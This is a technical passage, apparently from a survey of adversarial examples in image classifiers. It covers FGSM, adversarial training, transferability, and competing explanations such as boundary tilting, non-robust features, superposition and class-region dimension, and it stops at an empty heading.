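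According to the caption, 0.007 matches the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixel values to real numbers. Goodfellow later wrote in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change affects only the 32-bit numbers fed to the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit picture in print. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a change the size of the smallest bit would normally alter the stored value. If the later statement is right, saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would undo the attack.

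The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports a later measurement by Kurakin and colleagues of how often the attack works on ImageNet. FGSM caused an error rate of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 pixel steps out of 255. Across this sixteenfold range of budgets, the error rate varied by only about six points, less than one would expect if the loss kept rising in a straight line.

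Goodfellow and colleagues reported error rates for smaller images:

| Model | Images | $\epsilon$ | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3 versus 7 | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

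Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, and softmax regression extends it to more than two. Before the attack, the logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of the digits.

These budgets are large. A change of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 pixel steps, so the argument about the precision of digital images doesn't apply. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice by pointing out that an MNIST pixel is nearly always either ink or blank, and that people read the altered digits easily. Still, changing all 784 values by 0.25 gives an l2 length of 7, compared with about 1.8 for the perturbations Szegedy and colleagues found for their larger sigmoid network. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't comparable with a budget of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

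The table shows that a single step along the signs of the gradient is enough to fool these networks, but not that they are vulnerable because they are close to linear. Any smooth function looks linear over a short enough distance, and the step works at least as well when the loss curves upward. Goodfellow and colleagues offered more direct evidence by moving one digit, a 4, back and forth along its FGSM direction and plotting a maxout network's ten logits. The curves consisted of straight segments, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of $\epsilon$. But a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so only the length of the segments is informative, and the plot shows this for a single digit.

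### Logistic regression, where the attack is exact

For logistic regression, FGSM needs no approximation. Let the label $y$ be 1 or $-1$, and let the margin be $y(w \cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is

$$\zeta\big(-y(w \cdot x + b)\big), \qquad \zeta(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$$

The loss always rises when the margin falls, so its gradient with respect to the image has the sign $-y\,\text{sign}(w)$, and FGSM lowers the margin by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. No other perturbation within the budget lowers it further. If pixel values may leave the valid range, the 99% error rate is therefore the worst case, and the linear classifier's robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.25$ is 1%. For a deep network, accuracy under FGSM is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

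Training on FGSM examples instead of the original images minimizes

$$\zeta\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big)$$

The formula in the 2015 paper also multiplies the term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ by $y$. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) traced this to a missing label in the gradient and noted that it makes the penalty asymmetric. For the class with $y = -1$, the penalty would reward large weights.

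The corrected formula resembles l1 weight decay, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the loss. The difference is that the adversarial term sits inside $\zeta$. With $\|w\|_1 = 7.84$ and both $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ equal to 0.25, the losses for three images are:

| Margin before the attack | Ordinary loss | Loss on the FGSM example | Ordinary loss plus l1 weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
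| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.28 | 2.27 |
| −5 | 5.01 | 6.96 | 6.97 |

Adversarial training and weight decay add almost the same penalty for an image that the classifier gets badly wrong. For an image with a margin of 10, the attack can't change the answer and adversarial training adds almost no penalty, while weight decay still adds the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the adversarial penalty can fade once the classifier becomes confident enough. They acknowledged that this might not happen, and that adversarial training worsens the fit of a model that already fits its training data poorly.

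They also thought that weight decay overestimates what an attacker can do. With several classes, it treats each class score as if the attacker could perturb it independently, but usually no single perturbation aligns with all the weight vectors. When they applied l1 weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the training error stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients brought no benefit. Adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.25$ worked well on the same kind of network.

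Galloway and colleagues objected that nobody had tried weight decay on the logistic regression model itself, so they tried it. They initialized the weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and trained with l2 weight decay. The FGSM error at the same budget fell from 99% to 59%, while the error on unmodified digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. Strong l1 weight decay from a random initialization brought the FGSM error down to 43%, with about the same error on unmodified digits.

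These classifiers are all linear with 784 inputs and differ only in their weights. Ordinary training leaves small weights on pixels near the border, where 3s and 7s hardly differ. Those weights increase $\|w\|_1$, and so strengthen the attack, but barely help to tell the digits apart. Linearity in many dimensions makes a large shift possible, but the size of the shift depends on training.

Galloway and colleagues also disputed that the adversarial penalty fades by itself. In their runs with $\epsilon = 0.25$, most images stayed in the part of the loss where the penalty acts at full strength, and training shrank the weights until few were left. The resulting classifier misclassified about 4% of the unmodified digits and 29% of the FGSM examples. It looked robust by that measure, but setting a few pixels to 1, which the l-infinity budget doesn't allow, reduced its accuracy to chance.

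### Training deep networks on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues expected more from deep networks than from linear classifiers. A linear classifier can't stay constant around every training image and still give different images different answers. A network with a large enough hidden layer can approximate such a function, though ordinary training gives it no reason to. To supply one, they trained on a mixture of two losses:

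$$\alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, their first guess, and didn't tune it. The procedure makes new adversarial examples against the current weights at every step, and FGSM is fast enough to do this throughout training. It then updates the weights as though the perturbation were fixed. The sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the update can't account for how the new weights will change the perturbation. Small rotations of the image toward the gradient don't have this problem, but training on them reduced the test error much less.

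The test was permutation-invariant MNIST, in which a method may not use information about which pixels are neighbors. *Maxout Networks* (2013) had reported a test error of 0.94% for a maxout network trained with dropout. Adversarial training reduced it to 0.84%. That is ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images, a difference that chance could explain.

Adversarial training gave a clearer result on a larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240. Without adversarial training, this network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%. With it, four of five runs had an error of 0.77% and the other had 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. Goodfellow and colleagues decided when to stop training by tracking the error on adversarial examples made from held-out images, because the error on the unmodified images had levelled off. The 0.782% average was the best published result for this version of MNIST,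 though statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% that another method had reached.

The network also became harder to attack with FGSM. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, the error fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

In the same experiment, adversarial examples made for the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made with the trained network's own gradient. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. FGSM was therefore missing some of the trained network's adversarial examples, and the network's true robust accuracy was lower than the 82.1% measured with the direct attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the network only with the one-step attack they had trained it on, and stronger attacks later broke networks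 trained this way.

### Noise, ensembles, generative models and RBF networks

To check whether adversarial training helps simply because it shows the network altered images, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on images with random noise of the same size added. Networks trained with noise that moved every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ had an FGSM error of 86.2%, and those trained with noise drawn uniformly from between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ had an error of 90.4%. A network trained on unaltered images had an error of 89.4%, so random noise was nearly useless as a defense. This fits the calculation for the linear score, in which random changes mostly cancel.

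Another possibility was that each network has its own quirks, which would average out over many networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an ensemble of twelve maxout networks trained with different random seeds. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on FGSM examples made for the whole ensemble and still 87.9% on examples made for only one member, so the twelve networks must share most of their weaknesses.

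Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a generative model, which learns what digits look like and not just how to tell them apart, and so might reject unnatural inputs. The model, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, misclassified 0.88% of the unmodified digits and 97.5% of the FGSM examples. They noted that another kind of generative training might still help.

Goodfellow and colleagues came closest to testing linearity itself in an experiment with radial basis function (RBF) networks. An RBF unit responds strongly to inputs near a stored center and hardly at all elsewhere, so it is far from linear. A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM examples at $\epsilon = 0.25$. Its average confidence was 1.2% on those mistakes and 60.6% on unmodified digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled.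 Robust accuracy, as usually defined, ignores confidence, so a network with a 55.4% error rate is not robust by that measure.

The comparison is also biased toward the linear explanation. FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear, so it should do worse on a less linear network even if that network has just as many adversarial examples. A search that follows the curvature might find more of them. Goodfellow and colleagues didn't report the RBF network's error on unmodified digits, and they couldn't train deeper networks of this kind to a low error. To show that linearity is the main cause, they would have needed a less linear network that was equally accurate and resisted attacks that don't rely on linearity.

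Tests on random images gave some further support to the linear argument. A linear score keeps growing with distance from the training data, so a nearly linear network should be confident about inputs that resemble nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network did so for 98.35% of the images, softmax regression for 59.8% and the RBF network for none. However, adversarial examples are close to real digits, unlike these noise images.

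Researchers still disagree about the linear explanation. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) used a linear toy model to derive a formula for attacks restricted to random directions, and found that real networks followed it closely. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that a linear account does not easily explain why attacks with many steps beat FGSM. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear a network is, which assumes a link between linearity and vulnerability to FGSM that the 2015 experiments left open.

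### Why the same examples fool different networks

Goodfellow and colleagues called transfer the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples and claimed to give the first explanation of it. On the linear view, a perturbation works whenever it is large enough and points at least partly along the gradient. Many directions meet this condition, and if two networks have similar gradients, a direction that works for one will often work for the other. If adversarial examples came from extreme non-linearity instead, two networks would have no obvious reason to fail on the same images, let alone give the same wrong answer.

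"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that different networks have similar gradients because networks trained by the methods of the time all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. That classifier's weights are much the same whichever part of the data it is trained on, because learning generalizes.

The linear argument predicts that different models will often agree on the wrong class, which can't be checked from the tables of Szegedy and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and tested them on a softmax regression model and a shallow RBF network. Softmax regression chose the maxout network's wrong class for 54.6% of the examples, and the RBF network for 16.0%. Much of this difference arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. Among the examples that both models got wrong, softmax regression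 agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

The 30-point gap fits the prediction. But the RBF network's 54.3% is far above the 11% that random guessing among nine wrong classes would give. Some digits are probably easy to mistake for particular others whatever the model, such as a 4 for a 9. The RBF network also predicted softmax regression's class 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that the RBF network has a strong linear component. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and they acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain every mistake that transfers.

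In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017) measured how many mutually perpendicular directions of perturbation can fool a model. Suppose that a perturbation needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the effect it would have if it pointed along the gradient. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of mutually perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ of these directions can each reach $\alpha$. If 15% of the full effect is enough, up to 44 of these directions can work.

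"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports an average of 44 perpendicular directions in which a perturbation with an l2 length of 5 fooled a fully connected MNIST network. Of these, 25 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random combinations of these directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The overlap was much smaller between two convolutional networks, where 15 directions fooled the first and only about 2 of those also fooled the second.

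They also found that, along an adversarial direction, MNIST digits were on average 1.64 from the decision boundary of the attacked network, and that a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation of length 5 therefore usually crosses both, which fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that their perturbations transferred better when enlarged.

Some perturbations fool several models even though they are computed without using any model. Tramèr and colleagues shifted 3s toward the average 7 and 7s toward the average 3 by an l2 distance of 4, which left the digits readable. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. All three therefore rely to some extent on the difference between the class averages, as the linear account would suggest, though the convolutional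 network relies on it least.

Adversarial examples do tend to transfer between models with similar gradients. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that the more closely two models' gradients aligned, the more similar the perturbations an attack produced for them. Models don't have to be linear for their gradients to align, and the alignment could have other causes. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues attribute it to the way networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. The stored concepts then overlap and interfere, and networks trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference.

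Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which transfer fails. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to distinguish 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of the adversarial examples transferred between them. Then they altered two pixels in the center of every image, so that the two values had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear classifier can't use this difference, because neither pixel is informative by itself, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two values and classify every image correctly. Once both were trained on the altered images, the ordinary gradient attack fooled only the linear classifier, and flipping the signs of the two central pixels fooled only the quadratic one, so an attacker had to make both changes at once to fool both.

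## Experiments that test the competing explanations

A step along the gradient can fool a network whatever the cause of its adversarial examples, so the success of FGSM doesn't establish that cause. Later researchers tested the linearity explanation more directly and proposed other causes: decision boundaries that run too close to the data, useful but fragile patterns in the images, hidden layers that store more features than they have dimensions, and class regions that fill almost all of image space.

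### Direct tests of linearity

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that neither linearity nor high dimension is enough to produce adversarial examples. In the linear argument, the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels, but they replied that the score itself grows at the same rate, so the ratio stays constant.

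To check this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and added slight noise. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7% of the digits. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an l2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths correspond to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so multiplying the dimension by more than 50 didn't make the attack harder to see. However, the enlarged digits contain almost no new information, because neighboring pixels repeat each other. The experiment therefore doesn't test images in which higher resolution adds detail that a classifier can learn to use, as in a sharper photograph.

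They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class put weights near zero on the left half and equal weights on the right. An attacker who follows the gradient from an image with a black right half reaches the boundary only when all 5,000 pixels on that side have turned mid-gray, and a person couldn't classify that image either.

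This refutes the claim that any linear classifier with enough inputs is vulnerable, but not the formula behind FGSM. If each weight on the right is 1, a black image has a score 2,500 below the boundary, and a budget of 0.1 moves the score by only $\epsilon\|w\|_1 = 500$, so the formula correctly predicts that the attack fails. But the formula takes the weights as given, so it can't explain why training produces vulnerable weights on some problems and not on others.

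One can measure a deep network's linearity directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so any straight line through image space breaks into segments on which the network is linear. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur gave an algorithm that finds every break. They applied it to the line from an image to its misclassified FGSM version, and to a line of the same length in a random direction, using networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The line to the FGSM version crossed many segments, whereas the linear explanation, taken literally, puts both images on the same one. On one of the two datasets, the FGSM line had a median of 1.36 times as many segments per unit of distance as the random line. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so roughly a quarter of the FGSM lines had no more segments per unit of distance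 than the random lines.

The number of segments is a poor measure of how much the function bends, since a thousand short segments can form an almost straight line. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. They differed by more than 250% on average, so the tangent plane that FGSM relies on approximates the network poorly over that distance.

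The literal form of the linear explanation is therefore wrong, but a weaker form is still consistent with the results. The gradient at the original image can be accurate enough to find a perturbation that causes a misclassification, even where the network is far from linear. The total change in the logits along the line determines whether the attack works, and it depends only on the part of each gradient that points along the perturbation, so the other parts can change completely without affecting the result. If the gradient kept its direction and became 3.5 times as long, the measured difference would be 250% and FGSM would work better than predicted.

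Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer segments for the same change in the input, which suggests that they are more linear than ordinary networks. This is hard to reconcile with the linear explanation, because if too much linearity caused the vulnerability, these networks should be less linear. A linear function is safe when its gradient is small, but this would mean that the vulnerability depends on the size of the gradient rather than on linearity.

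### Boundaries that tilt toward the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different cause, the angle of the decision boundary. Real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. The training data determine where the boundary should cut through this sheet but barely constrain the angle of the cut. A boundary perpendicular to the sheet is far from most images. If it is tilted until it is almost parallel to the sheet, it still cuts in the same place and gives the data nearly the same labels, but it now passes just above or below every image. A small perturbation toward the boundary can then change an image's label, though a random perturbation rarely points in that direction.

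Tanay and Griffin measured how far a linear classifier leans by its deviation angle, the angle between its weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. For normally distributed data, they calculated how many labels change when the boundary leans toward a direction in which the images hardly vary. If the variance in this direction is a millionth of the variance in the direction that separates the classes, increasing the deviation angle from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images. But the distance from the images to the boundary shrinks to about $\cos 81° / \cos 9° \approx 16\%$ of what it was.

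Tanay and Griffin showed that training can produce such a lean by training SVMs on the 3s and 7s with different levels of regularization, which controls how hard the SVM tries to fit every training image. The deviation angle was about 4 degrees with strong regularization and about 83 degrees with very weak regularization, where the training error approached zero and the test error went up. With very weak regularization, the weight vector and the perturbations that fooled the SVM also looked like random noise. These perturbations resembled the faint patterns that fool GoogLeNet much more than the visible smudges needed to fool a well-regularized linear classifier.

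Because of this resemblance, Tanay and Griffin hypothesized that overfitting also causes the adversarial examples of deep networks, through a non-linear version of the same lean, but they tested only linear classifiers. Their own results count against the part about overfitting. When they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training and chose the regularization that gave the best accuracy, the test error fell to 1.2% but the deviation angle was about 86 degrees. Rescaling by PCA whitening instead gave an error of 1.5% and perturbations about $10^{-18}$ long, because it had magnified rounding errors in directions in which the digits don't vary. Both SVMs classified new digits well, so a boundary can lean steeply without overfitting in the usual sense.

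### Fragile patterns that help classification

If overfitting is the cause, an adversarial perturbation reflects accidents of one training set and should be useless for classifying new images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the perturbations contain real information about the classes. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labeled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

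$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize the use of such features.

A hypothetical example shows how a feature that predicts the class well can make a classifier easy to attack. Each image consists of two numbers. The first averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 84% of the time, and 82% of the time when an attacker can change the image by an l2 distance of up to 0.1. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its average divided by its variance, so the second number gets 125 times the weight of the first.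 This classifier is right 99.6% of the time without an attack, but only 2.6% of the time under the same attack.

The best classifier in this example also has a deviation angle of about 87 degrees. Its boundary leans toward a direction of low variance because that direction is informative, with no overfitting involved. Ilyas and colleagues analyzed the general version of this problem and proved that adversarial training acts as though every direction varied more than it does:

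$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

Here $\Sigma$ contains the true variances, $\Sigma_r$ the ones that adversarial training learns, and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the budget grows. With $\lambda = 100$, the second number in the example gets only about four times the weight of the first. Clean accuracy drops to 89% and accuracy under attack rises to 78%.

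### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. For CIFAR-10 they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a standard network, a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. For each training image they chose a target class, either at random or by moving one class along a fixed list, so that every cat became a deer.
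3. They attacked the standard network with 100 small gradient steps toward the target class, keeping the perturbation within an l2 length of 0.5.
4. They saved the altered image with the target class as its label. A person sees a cat with the label "deer".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on the ordinary test set, with no perturbations and with the correct labels.

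They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet that has nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, and used a budget of 3. The new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images was:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

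With random targets, the visible content of an image is unrelated to its label. The only link between an image and the label "deer" is the perturbation that made the original network classify it as a deer. If that perturbation had exploited a quirk of the original network, the new network could have memorized the training set, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs would have been no better than 10%. It reached 63.3%, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also appear in ordinary photographs of deer.

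The set with shifted targets is a harder test. There the visible content predicts the label perfectly, but it predicts the wrong class. A network that relied on shapes would learn to call every cat a deer and get almost every test image wrong. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the network relied heavily on the faint patterns even though the shapes were available. (The ImageNet figures are less easy to compare with chance. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes, so if the test set keeps those proportions, answering "dog" every time would score about 58%. Neither way of choosing targets teaches a network to do that, however.)

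Another experiment went in the opposite direction and tried to remove the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and looked at its last hidden layer. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until this layer responded as it did to the original. The result keeps what the robust network responds to and little else. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any adversarial examples. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one. The accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set were:

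| How the network learned | Clean accuracy | Under attack, l2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, l2 budget 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

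Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered the robust accuracy by at most two percentage points. The result held for new networks with a different architecture, so the images were not just encoding the first network's weights. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training method or architecture. However, the new network was much less robust than the original, and the procedure requires a robust network to start with.

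Non-robust features could also explain transfer. Two networks that learn from similar data will find many of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that changes one of these patterns fools both. The linear argument attributes transfer to similar gradients, and shared features would explain why the gradients are similar. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the CIFAR-10 set with shifted targets. Adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this set. Their account predicts this result, but five architectures provide only modest evidence.

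They also used these results to argue against Tanay and Griffin's guess that adversarial examples in deep networks are a product of overfitting. If a new network can learn about the classes from the perturbations, overfitting can't be the whole explanation. They objected to the linear explanation because some adversarial examples violate local linearity and less linear classifiers are no more robust.

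### Critiques and replies

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published a set of comments on this work, introduced by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. The original team answered the main objections in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) and wrote that the comments had refined their understanding.

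In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) looked for another way the new network could have learned. An attack toward "deer" might also add robust deer features to the image that are too faint to notice but that a network could learn to amplify. Goh found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the set with random targets. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge the leak and call it small, although it is about a quarter of the total. The set with shifted targets is a better answer, because its robust features point strongly toward the wrong class and a faint leak toward the target should not outweigh them.

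Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, raised a different objection, to the definition of a non-robust feature. A feature could be the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. The sum correlates with the label because of its robust part, and an attacker can flip it through its fragile part, so it meets the formal definition without containing any useful fragile pattern. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this, but replied that their experiments rule it out as an explanation of the results, because a new network would learn nothing from a perturbation that changed only the useless part.

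The most important objection to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) is that some adversarial examples are bugs. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier and don't reflect any property of the data. They don't transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them with the target labels doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist. They replied that their findings show one source of vulnerability without excluding others, and that useful non-robust features would keep networks vulnerable even if every bug disappeared. They also argued that the result supports their explanation of transfer, since networks learned nothing useful from the perturbations that failed to transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created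 Equal* (2026) builds on the distinction by treating "adversarial bugs" as a separate category from examples that use non-robust features.

Some perturbations made by a standard attack contain real information about the target class. This claim is narrower than the title, but it held up in the exchange, and it is enough to refute any account in which all adversarial examples are accidents. How large a share of adversarial examples work this way remains unclear.

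### Features that share dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. A hidden layer with 20 units can have at most 20 mutually perpendicular directions. If features are rarely active at the same time, a network can store many more than 20 by giving them directions that are only roughly perpendicular, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates the others, and the network learns to suppress this interference by filtering out weak signals.

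An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose the target feature's direction overlaps with those of 50 other features by 0.1 each. Raising each of those features by 0.1 raises the target feature by $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, which may be enough to overcome the suppression. The linear argument uses the same sum, but over pixels instead of hidden features.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a toy model that squeezes 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. When all the features are active all the time, the model doesn't use superposition. The rarer they are, the more of them it packs in. This let the researchers intervene in both directions:

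- They changed the amount of superposition by training 30 models on data in which features were active between 100% and 10% of the time. The models with more superposition were more vulnerable, meaning that an l2 perturbation of 10% of the average input length caused a larger reconstruction error. There was one dip, where the features had arranged themselves in opposite pairs.
- They changed the robustness by training the same models on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. The models became less vulnerable and packed fewer features into each dimension. Many were even more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

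Making features rarer also changes the data used to measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the models look more robust and so hide part of the effect. The same trend appears after adversarial training, which doesn't change the data in this way.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether more robust versions of a real network, ResNet18, have less superposition. They used versions that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with l2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Because nobody knows the true features of such a network, they measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned features, and measured the error. The error was smaller in more robust networks, which is consistent with a reduction in superposition. They acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in ResNet18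 and see whether robustness changed as a result.

Gorton and Lewis knew of no other change that could lower the error. Under the account based on non-robust features, the same result could arise with cause and effect reversed. If adversarial training makes a network discard thousands of fragile patterns, the network has fewer features to store, and superposition falls as a result.

They also counted how many autoencoder features were active. In the last group of layers, clean images activated 126 on average, FGSM examples 128 and examples from an attack with many steps 351. The FGSM figure is a problem for the claim that interference is how attacks work in general, unless FGSM does its damage in earlier layers. In the first layer it did activate more features than clean images, 46 compared with 36. (A plotting error in the original version exaggerated these differences, and the paper corrected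 it in September 2025.)

### The dimension of a class region

In the most recent of these accounts, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 90%. They argue that this set, which includes images that no camera would produce, extends in so many directions that every image lies close to it.

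To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability of the class passes 90%. They then measure how evenly the samples spread over different directions, using the participation ratio:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbors, and gives a lower bound on the dimension.

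For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For a standard ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. It was similarly high for CLIP, which matches images to descriptions, and a string of random letters gave the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

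They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, ranged from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had a clearly lower dimension, though the most robust still had a participation ratio of about 250. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the deer, dog and horse classes had the lowest dimensions, at 80 to 140, and their samples were recognizable as animals. Almost everywhere else, the samples looked like noise. ImageNet networks showed the same negative correlation between robust accuracy and dimension.

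The sampling method helps to produce the correlation, which weakens it as evidence of a cause. On a fragile network, a tiny change to noise is enough to make the network confidently classify it as a cat, so the samples remain almost pure noise. Pure noise varies equally in all directions, which gives a participation ratio near the maximum. On a robust network, the search has to change the noise more. The measured dimension therefore depends partly on how easily gradient steps can fool the network, which is close to what robust accuracy measures. The paper's data fit this explanation, since the distance between the samples and the starting noise falls toward zero as the dimension rises.

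Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a geometric model in which the class region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in $D$-dimensional space. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid contains a term $(D-d)/6$, which shrinks as $d$ grows. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. But that still leaves a distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows. The model therefore explains why a higher dimension brings the region closer, but not why the region comes close enough for real attacks.

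### Which accounts can hold together

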